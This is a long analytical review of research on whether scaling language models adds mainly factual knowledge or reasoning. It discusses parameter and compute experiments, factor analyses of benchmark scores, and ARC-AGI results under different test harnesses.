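One possible reason was the mix of training text, about 58% of which was rich in factual knowledge and only 20% of which was code. The models may have needed more training text before they had seen enough code. Roberts and colleagues tested this at their smallest compute budget by varying the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85%. The best model size for each skill rose with that skill's share of the text. But at equal shares, the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code.

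Code may be easier to compress than factual knowledge. A model that has learned how a loop works can predict thousands of loops, whereas the year a museum opened helps to predict little else. But code also contains many facts, such as the rules of each language. Tests that covered many programming languages seemed to need larger models than tests of Python alone, perhaps because a model has to remember the rules of each rare language separately, though this could not be checked rigorously.

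This result is evidence against the claim that more internet text adds mainly facts. At a fixed compute budget, knowledge benefited more from extra parameters, while the stand-in for reasoning benefited more from extra text. The long-tail argument does not distinguish between the effects of parameters and text.

The experiments were very small, though. The largest compute budget was about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's, and the smallest, the only one that controls for the mix of text, was about a hundred-thousandth. At the smallest budget, the best model size shifted by 30% to almost 50%, depending on the training mix and on which text the researchers used to measure error. At the three largest budgets, changing the text used to measure error still shifted it by more than 10%. So the difference between skills may well shrink as models grow, and these percentages are not a reliable basis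 for planning a frontier model.

### Answering immediately and answering after thought

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked 15 models the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, the model had to reply with a single letter. In the other, it reasoned at length first. They treated the immediate score as a measure of knowledge and the improvement after reasoning as a measure of reasoning ability. These are some of their results on MMLU:

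| Model | Immediate score | Score after reasoning | Gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA, 3 billion | 52.4 | 55.9 | 3.5 | 35.9% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 60.3 | 65.7 | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| LLaMA, 70 billion | 81.1 | 82.4 | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 79.5 | 81.1 | 1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
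| QwQ, 32 billion | 77.7 | 85.6 | 7.9 | 54.6% | 5.5% |

From the smallest LLaMA to the largest, the immediate score rose by 46 points. The gain from reasoning rose until 8 billion parameters and then fell. Yang and colleagues conclude that size helps knowledge more than reasoning, and that it mainly makes reasoning more "prudent", in that large models seldom talk themselves out of a right answer. (The paper's conclusion contradicts its abstract on which of the two gains more, but the scores support the abstract.)

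I don't think the fall after 8 billion parameters means much. The 70-billion-parameter model got only 19% of the questions wrong at first, so reasoning had little left to correct. If it had started from the smaller model's immediate score of 60.3 but corrected and spoiled answers at its own rates, it would have corrected 38.1% of the 39.7 points it was missing and spoiled 7.2% of the 60.3 it had. That is a gain of almost 11 points, twice the smaller model's. The questions the larger model got wrong at first are probably also the hardest ones, so correcting 38% of them may take better reasoning than correcting 40% of an easier set.

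Comparing the two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and Qwen, is more informative. QwQ, which its developer trained specifically to reason, scored slightly lower than Qwen when answering immediately, so by this measure it knew no more. But it corrected 55% of its wrong answers, while Qwen corrected 34%. Among the ordinary Qwen models, a twentyfold increase in size, from 1.5 billion parameters to 32 billion, raised the correction rate by only four percentage points. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the ordinary models needed special instructions to reason at length and QwQ did not. Even so, training for reasoning seems to have improved the ability to correct wrong answers far more than size did.

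A deeper weakness is that the method may count some quick reasoning as knowledge. A model that replies with one letter has still performed many operations in its layers, and it may have worked something out along the way. Counting that reasoning as knowledge would make reasoning appear to depend less on model size than it does. Yang and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions and no model with more than 100 billion parameters.

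### More experts or more passes

Normally, a larger model can store more information and also does more computation per token. Two unusual designs make it possible to change one without the other.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its groups of parameters, called experts, for each token, so a developer can add experts to increase its storage with almost no extra computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with ordinary ones on two invented tasks. The first was to memorize a phone book of up to three million random names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total number of parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model that used only 42 million parameters at a time beat an ordinary model ten times that size. The second task was to find the shortest route between two points in a new network of 50 points.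 Adding experts hardly improved accuracy on this task, which depended on the number of parameters used for each token.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. A model passes information about each token from layer to layer as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. To tell whether two towns have a neighbour in common, the model has to combine information about both sets of neighbours in one list. If the list is too short, extra experts can't help, because each receives the same short list. Jelassi and colleagues proved, for models with a single layer, that no number of experts makes up for insufficient width, while an ordinary model that is wide enough can solve the problem.

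Jelassi and colleagues then trained models on about 65 billion tokens of real text and found much the same. Scores on factual questions rose with total parameters. On common-sense and mathematics tests, mixture-of-experts models did worse than ordinary models with the same total. When the comparison was instead between models that predicted text equally well, the two designs were about equal at reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models did better on factual questions. So two models can have the same loss and have learned different things. This also implies that adding experts helps reasoning somewhat, to the extent that it reduces the loss, but that it takes a lot of parameters to do so. All of these models were small by current standards.

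A looped model does the opposite. It sends its input through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens and compared them with a 24-layer model of a billion parameters. The last column of the table covers simple puzzles such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, what is d?":

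| Model | Facts from memory | Questions with a source | Mathematics word problems | Simple puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, used once | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, used twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, with only the middle ones repeated | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 24 layers, used once | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

The second, third and fourth models do the same amount of computation, but only the fourth has 24 layers' worth of parameters. Using 12 layers twice closed about a third of the gap in factual recall, but it beat the fourth model on word problems and puzzles.

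The third row doesn't fit this pattern, because repeating only the middle layers also recovered almost all of the lost recall without adding parameters. Perhaps recall also takes computation, since a model has to find a fact as well as store it. Or perhaps models this small, after this little training, had not used all their storage capacity. In either case, trivia scores don't measure storage alone.

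*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured storage more directly, using the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's work. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether or not they looped, but looped models were better at using what they had learned. One test asked for the remainder when a long arithmetic expression is divided by 23, without writing out the steps. On the hardest version, a two-layer model scored 7.5%, and the same model looped six times scored 78%. An ordinary 12-layer model, which used the same amount of computation but had six times as many layers to store, scored 35%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three facts together.

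The storage test used models of only 1 to 40 million parameters, but Zhu and colleagues also trained looped models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. These matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. Other developers had trained many of those ordinary models on different text, so I put more weight on the small controlled tests. Looping also has a limit. The looped models were trained with four passes, and when the 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model used eight, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 65% to 39%.

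The two designs give the clearest separation of recall from reasoning in this literature. Adding parameters without adding computation per token mostly improves recall, while adding computation with the same parameters mostly improves reasoning. Scaling up an ordinary model adds both parameters and computation, so it is hard to tell from its scores alone what improved.

### Why does arithmetic behave like memory?

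Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memory inside a trained model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They used curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises with a small change to its parameters in a given direction.

A model's loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply along some directions in parameter space, where a small change destroys the model's ability to recite the passage. Those directions matter for hardly anything else, so the loss looks nearly flat along them when averaged over a large body of text. It stays moderately curved along directions that the model uses for many kinds of text. Merullo and colleagues therefore split many of the model's parameters into components, ranked the components by average curvature and removed the flattest.

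To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of its training text and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 48. After the edit it did so far less often. It also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions when the prompt included a source. On some logical tasks it improved.

This is odd, because people usually think of arithmetic as the standard example of following a procedure. The simplest explanation is that language models store many results, as people do with multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues more cautiously suggest that arithmetic relies on specialized directions, whether or not the model has memorized a particular sum.

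I think the caution is justified, because average curvature measures how widely a model uses a component. A component that adds numbers perfectly but matters for only one token in ten thousand would look almost flat, so the edit might remove it even though it is a real procedure and not a table of answers. Precision could also matter, because a crude edit adds some error to everything the model does. A slight error is enough to make a sum wrong, but it may not change the answer to a yes-or-no logical question.

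Saunshi and colleagues showed that addition doesn't need much storage. They trained a model with a single layer to add up to 32 three-digit numbers. The model failed almost completely when it applied the layer once, but when it applied the layer 12 times, it got 99.6% of the longest sums right, with about a twelfth of the parameters of a 12-layer model. So a network can learn addition as a compact procedure, at least when it trains on nothing else. A language model trains on sums scattered through ordinary text and may instead learn a mixture of stored answers and shortcuts.

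In the psychologists' terms, arithmetic is a crystallized ability, a narrow method that someone has learned well. The edit by Merullo and colleagues separates what a model uses everywhere from what it uses rarely, which isn't the same as separating reasoning from memory. The finding is still useful to anyone who hopes to reduce a model to its core, since doing so might remove its arithmetic. A calculator could easily replace that, but other narrow skills may have no substitute.

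### Pages with facts and pages with methods

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Laura Ruis and colleagues, examines the training text, whereas the experiments above examine the model. It estimates how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The estimate approximates how an answer would have changed if the model had never trained on that document.

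For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type. These documents often demonstrated the method in a formula or a piece of code, but they usually didn't contain the answers or the intermediate steps.

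This is the strongest evidence that internet text teaches methods as well as facts. It also suggests why reasoning and recall scale differently. A model has to store a museum's opening year to answer one question, whereas a hundred pages on calculating slopes all teach the same method, which works for every slope. A model can therefore keep improving at the method as it trains on more text, without needing much more space, which is roughly what Roberts and colleagues found for code.

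The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a tiny part of the training text, so the answers to the reasoning questions may have been elsewhere in it. This is less likely because the answers to the factual questions did turn up in a sample of the same size. A more serious limitation is that the reasoning questions were simple mathematics, with methods that many web pages explain. The experiment shows that models learn procedures from their training text, but it doesn't test whether they can devise a procedure that no page contains.

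These findings don't necessarily conflict with the result that arithmetic behaves like memory. To solve a word problem, a model has to know which steps to take and then calculate each one. It could learn the steps from general demonstrations and still recall "7 × 8 = 56" from a narrow set of memorized facts.

### When larger models do no better

Some kinds of reasoning do not reliably improve with model size. The psychologist Jean Piaget showed young children water being poured into a taller, thinner glass and asked whether the amount had changed. Tests of this kind, called conservation tasks, need almost no factual knowledge. A 2026 study tested 112 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on these tasks and found that larger models did not reliably do better.

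It is hard to know how much weight to give this result. A model may fail because it misreads the picture, in which case the task doesn't fairly test its reasoning. Web pages also seldom spell out what every adult finds obvious, so a model may see few demonstrations of it. But if general reasoning simply emerged from size, as the strongest believers in scale expect, a task that most children master by age eight should be among the first on which models improve.

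### Which version of the claim survives?

Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and many had fewer than one billion, so the exact numbers won't apply to frontier models. Developers now train models on far more text per parameter than OPT received, so newer models probably have less unused capacity, and removing 60% of their parameters could do more damage than Jin and colleagues saw. The apparent limit on reasoning at 8 billion parameters shouldn't apply to frontier models either, because it depends heavily on how many exam questions were left to correct.

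Other findings should hold up better. In Li's test of obscure facts, recall depended on size in models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, which agrees with the small experiments. Many frontier models use mixtures of experts, so their total size is probably a better guide to how much they know than to how well they reason. Developers have since gone much further in the direction suggested by the comparison of Qwen with QwQ, giving models more practice on problems and having them reason longer before each answer.

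Scaling adds more than facts, because internet text also teaches methods and larger models make better use of them. Gwern's view that general ability is the main product of scaling and facts are a by-product fits the evidence about text better than the evidence about parameters. The evidence supports a middle view, that scaling adds both but adds knowledge faster, and this holds most clearly for the number of parameters. Reasoning gains more from text that demonstrates methods, from additional computation on each token and from practice. A forecaster who knows only the next model's size can therefore make a fair guess at its trivia score, but not at how well it will reason.

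Chollet's version is harder to dismiss, because he counts learned methods as part of memory. Nearly every task here, from adding numbers to finding a route, has a method that a model could have learned in training. A model might improve at all of them without gaining any fluid ability.

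## Do test scores point to one general ability?

Experimenters can separate recall from reasoning by changing one feature of a model at a time. Psychologists can't do this with people, so they look for patterns in test scores, and several researchers have now done the same with language models. If the models that know the most also reason best on nearly every test, scaling may raise one general ability rather than two separate ones.

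### One dimension from many tests

Here are invented scores for six models:

| Model | Released | Trivia | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 52 | 36 | 33 |
| B | 2023 | 38 | 47 | 35 |
| C | 2023 | 36 | 34 | 49 |
| D | 2025 | 84 | 66 | 70 |
| E | 2025 | 68 | 83 | 67 |
| F | 2025 | 71 | 68 | 81 |

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The average correlation between two of these tests is 0.785, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that scores on one test perfectly predict scores on the other.

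Factor analysis tries to explain such correlations with a small number of hidden dimensions. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the models take the place of people, and the method separates the variation that the tests share from the variation peculiar to each test. A close relative, principal component analysis, is easier to follow. It gives every test the same average and spread, then finds the weighted average of the tests on which the models differ most. If all the tests correlate about equally, this first component captures the following share of the variation:

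share ≈ (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

K is the number of tests and r is their average correlation. For the invented scores, the share is (1 + 2 × 0.785) / 3, or 86%. Three unrelated tests would give 33%, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests also correlate. He inferred that people differ in a single general intelligence, g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) put the average correlation between people's test scores at 0.45 to 0.50, and say that a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

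Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the correlations could arise without any general ability, as long as the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 independent skills and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 skills, half of what each uses, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. This is close to what psychologists find in people, but a dozen such tests would almost certainly have no skill that all of them use.

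Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Thomson accepted the pattern but rejected that claim. His account applies easily to language models. They learn thousands of separate facts and methods from internet text, and a model with more training has learned more of them, so its scores rise on every test. A general factor would then appear even if Chollet was right that models have only a growing stock of learned pieces.

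### How strong is the general factor in models?

The earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the ability to predict ordinary text. The factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so a more general factor could still explain them.

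Comprehension, which included a test of factual recall, correlated more strongly with model size (0.70) than reasoning did (0.51). This fits the evidence that recall depends more on size than reasoning does, but the margins of error overlap widely. Models with extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting ordinary text, which is another reason not to judge a model by its loss. The factors fitted the scores poorly, as expected with barely more models than tasks. However, a second statistical method grouped the tasks similarly.

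Ilić and Gignac used a much larger dataset. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The average correlation between their 12 tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had expected four further factors, as in people: fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialized knowledge. They found only one further factor, which was weaker and combined knowledge with reading.

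Ilić and Gignac considered whether their general factor was intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired through training. Krakauer writes that they chose achievement, but their paper leaves the question open, mainly because none of the 12 tests was a good measure of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The interpretation of test scores depends heavily on how researchers label the tests. HellaSwag, for example, asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two "fluid reasoning" tests, both in mathematics, so it doesn't seem to measure the same thing as those two.

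Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor captured 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. They also gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing one. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of the standard benchmarks.

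In people, tests like Raven's are among the best measures of the general factor. If this near-zero correlation held up in a larger sample, the general factor in models would differ in content from the human one, even if the statistics look similar. Ten models are too few to establish that. The picture version also depends on visual perception, and models did worse when a puzzle came as an image instead of text. When Haznitrama and colleagues combined all their tests into one score, it correlated with the benchmark average at 0.86, so most of what they measured did rise with benchmark scores.

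### Newer models have more of everything

The invented table has a flaw that real data might also have. Within each year, the model that does best on one test does worse than average on the other two, so the correlations between tests within a year are all negative. The general factor comes entirely from the 2025 models being better at everything.

Krakauer checked for this in 19 models with scores on five tests: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variation. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation on each test. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation, and every pair of tests still had a positive correlation. So, unlike the invented models, real models that score above the trend for their release date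 on one test tend to do so on the others too.

Krakauer also used four of the tests to compare models from the same period:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained bigger models on more text, which raised every score together. They then began to specialize, and from September 2024 some released models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. These models' lead over others was larger on the hardest mathematics and science questions than on tests of broad recall. We would expect this if pretraining adds both knowledge and reasoning while later practice adds mainly reasoning.

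The figures are too weak to confirm it. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance alone would produce. With seven models and four tests, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffle in twenty, and with only four models it would do so more often. The last row is therefore compatible with almost any account of the general factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is more credible, but it may have another cause. As scores approach 100%, the remaining differences between models become small and partly random, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

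Krakauer also reports that, after removing the first component, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and infers that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Most of this effect is arithmetic. The first component is close to a model's average score, and a model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on others. With five tests, subtracting the average is enough to produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The remaining positive correlations, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between grade-school mathematics and coding, are more informative because they suggest that there may be smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

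Two other causes of correlation are harder to remove. Nearly all of these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers knew the benchmarks and tried to raise their models' scores on them. A company that prepares its model carefully for a mathematics test probably does the same for a coding test, so scores on both would rise together even if the two skills had nothing in common inside the model.

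### Is the general factor just size?

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that the general factor lacks construct validity because it mostly reflects how many parameters a model has. Across 4,395 models and 19 types of question, from logic puzzles to recognizing sarcasm, scores on different types had an average correlation of 0.64. The average fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that a model's size would predict, so size explained about a quarter of the correlation.

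An ordinary factor analysis of these scores gave one dominant factor, which captured 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then changed two things. The first was to let the factors depend directly on size. The second was to replace the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

θ is the model's ability, β is the difficulty of the task, c is the score from pure guessing, and α sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. On a test with four options, c is 0.25, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 62.5%. The curve allows for the fact that going from 89% to 99% usually takes a much larger improvement than going from 60% to 70%.

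With both the S-shaped curve and the adjustment for size, the dominant factor split into three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the single general ability was an illusion caused by size. But when Kearns used the curve without adjusting for size, the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve therefore split the general factor, and the adjustment for size had little effect.

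Size accounted for 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor. Kearns's method predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method that doesn't adjust for size in this way, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the unexplained half may still be due to scale, because Kearns adjusted for parameters but not for training text. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a model that trains on ten times as much text as another of the same size uses ten times the compute, and it will probably do better on most tasks. In this analysis, that advantage would count as ability. Researchers would need each model's training compute to find out how much of the general factor is due to scale, but many developers don't publish it.

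Of the three factors, simple counting and reading of formulas improved first as models grew, followed by logic and sarcasm. Only the largest models did well at the third, keeping track of several changes in sequence. Kearns interpreted the factors after seeing them, so this order is only suggestive, but Gwern's argument predicts the same order, with models learning the deeper regularities last.

### A single score in use

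A general factor can be useful even if nobody knows what causes it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve much like Kearns's, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. Epoch can therefore add harder benchmarks when models reach the top of the old ones.

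Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores of 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The strong correlations between benchmarks make such an index reasonable, because a model's score doesn't depend much on which tests it took. They also limit what a forecaster can infer from the trend, because a model that had learned many more facts could gain as many points as one that had become better at reasoning.

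### An uneven profile

Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, score knowledge, reasoning and memory separately. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a modern descendant of Cattell's work on human intelligence. There are ten, each worth 10 points:

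| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from knowledge, while 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that progress consists mainly of learning more facts, because GPT-4 already had 8 of the 10 points for knowledge, and a scale based on an educated adult doesn't measure the obscure facts that larger models keep learning. GPT-5 can also reason at length before answering, so its gains don't show what a bigger pretraining run alone would have achieved.

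The profile is more useful for showing what didn't change. Neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories, because neither could carry what it learned from one session to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights hide how serious this is. A system that scored 90% for speed and nothing for storage would still get 9 points, even though it could never learn anything lasting from experience. Developers work around the gap with very long prompts or external notes that the model can search. That may be enough for a task that takes an afternoon, but it is a poor substitute for long-term memory in a job that takes people several years to learn.

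The profile only covers models up to GPT-5, which is now 17 points behind the leader on Epoch's index, so the profile's scores for mathematics and reasoning probably understate what current models can do.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with taking its ten abilities from an existing theory, so that nobody can declare success by picking the areas in which a system is strong. But it notes that breadth here means covering all ten areas, not transferring skills to new conditions. A model could do well in all of them and still fail on a problem unlike anything in its training text.

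## Can models solve problems their training text did not cover?

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known attempt to test fluid ability without testing knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the first grid contains a red block of nine cells, a blue line of four and two green dots, and the second contains only the red block. In the next pair, a large yellow shape remains and a small red one is erased, so the rule can't be to keep whatever is red. In a third pair, the remaining shape is in a different corner, so the rule doesn't depend on position either. The solver should conclude that the rule is to erase everything except the largest shape. This requires a concept of an object and of "largest", but no textbook knowledge. A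 puzzle typically has only two to six demonstrations, and the next puzzle has a different rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded and that runs the tests, also keeps some puzzles off the internet. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it reports record scores only on two such sets, a private one and a "semi-private" one that it uses to test commercial models. It also checks that people can solve the puzzles. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. Each puzzle in the harder ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no training.

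Secrecy stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). In one maze-like game, the player has to discover that some shapes are guards and that others patrol. The player must experiment, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan a route. The score depends on both finishing and the number of actions taken, so trying everything at random scores poorly. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

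### The record so far

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3, preview version | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, released version | 3.0% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
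| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4o got nearly all their ability from pretraining. In the four years between them, much larger training runs raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by five points, while scores on knowledge exams rose sharply. This is close to what Chollet predicted. In March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first.

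OpenAI's o3 was a new kind of system that was trained with RLVR and reasoned at length before answering. Its two scores in December 2024 came from the same model, but the higher one took 172 times as much test-time compute. Half a year later, the released version scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles look much like those in ARC-AGI-1 but combine several rules or make a rule depend on context. Over the next fourteen months, reasoning models' scores rose above 90%.

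All the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table come from ARC Prize's own minimal setup. As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores for newer models, including 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2. These scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because *Results* doesn't state the setup and its score for GPT-6 matches the one from a more generous setup.

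### Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the model each new grid, carries out the model's chosen action and controls how much history the model can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes a long history.

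| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol struggled because the official harness discarded its reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced the amount of text it wrote to a sixth.

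With the Standard harness, the model starts each move with only the notes from the previous one. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. It is the fairer comparison with people, because a human tester remembers what she was thinking. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes that a generally intelligent system should manage under those conditions too.

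The gap between the harnesses also makes scores harder to compare over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large increase.

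Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing either model's parameters. ARC Prize hasn't verified this, and the method favours a high result because the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. Harness designers can also study the public games. But if even part of the gain holds up on hidden games, models had the necessary reasoning skills before they could organize them without help.

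### What produced the rise?

A larger store of facts is the least likely explanation, because very small models trained only on puzzles do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, scored roughly 45%, and that CompressARC scored 20% to 34% with no pretraining. Cognizant says its 75-million-parameter model, trained from scratch in a few hours, solved about 76% of the public test puzzles.

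These results confirm that ARC puzzles don't depend on internet knowledge, but they also make a high ARC-AGI-1 score weaker evidence of general intelligence. Cognizant's model can't hold a conversation or write a program, yet it outscores many systems that can. Its score fell to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so what it learned was narrow even among coloured-grid puzzles.

Pretraining may still matter as preparation. A model can't reason about guards and patrols in words unless it has learned language, and the top ARC-AGI-3 scores have all come from models trained on a great deal of text. Making the model larger may not be enough, though. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two groups of invented entities with the same pattern of relationships. They then tested whether a network could match each entity to its counterpart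 in the other group, as a person might match the sun to an atom's nucleus. The networks first memorized the relationships, then learned to chain two of them together, and only later learned to draw analogies.

Chaining improved steadily with network size, but analogy did not. Networks with a width of 64 almost never learned analogy, widths of 128 and 256 worked better, and a width of 512 made it harder to learn again. Minegishi and colleagues warn that different training settings might remove some of this pattern, and their networks were tiny. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the ability to handle new problems grows smoothly with parameter count.

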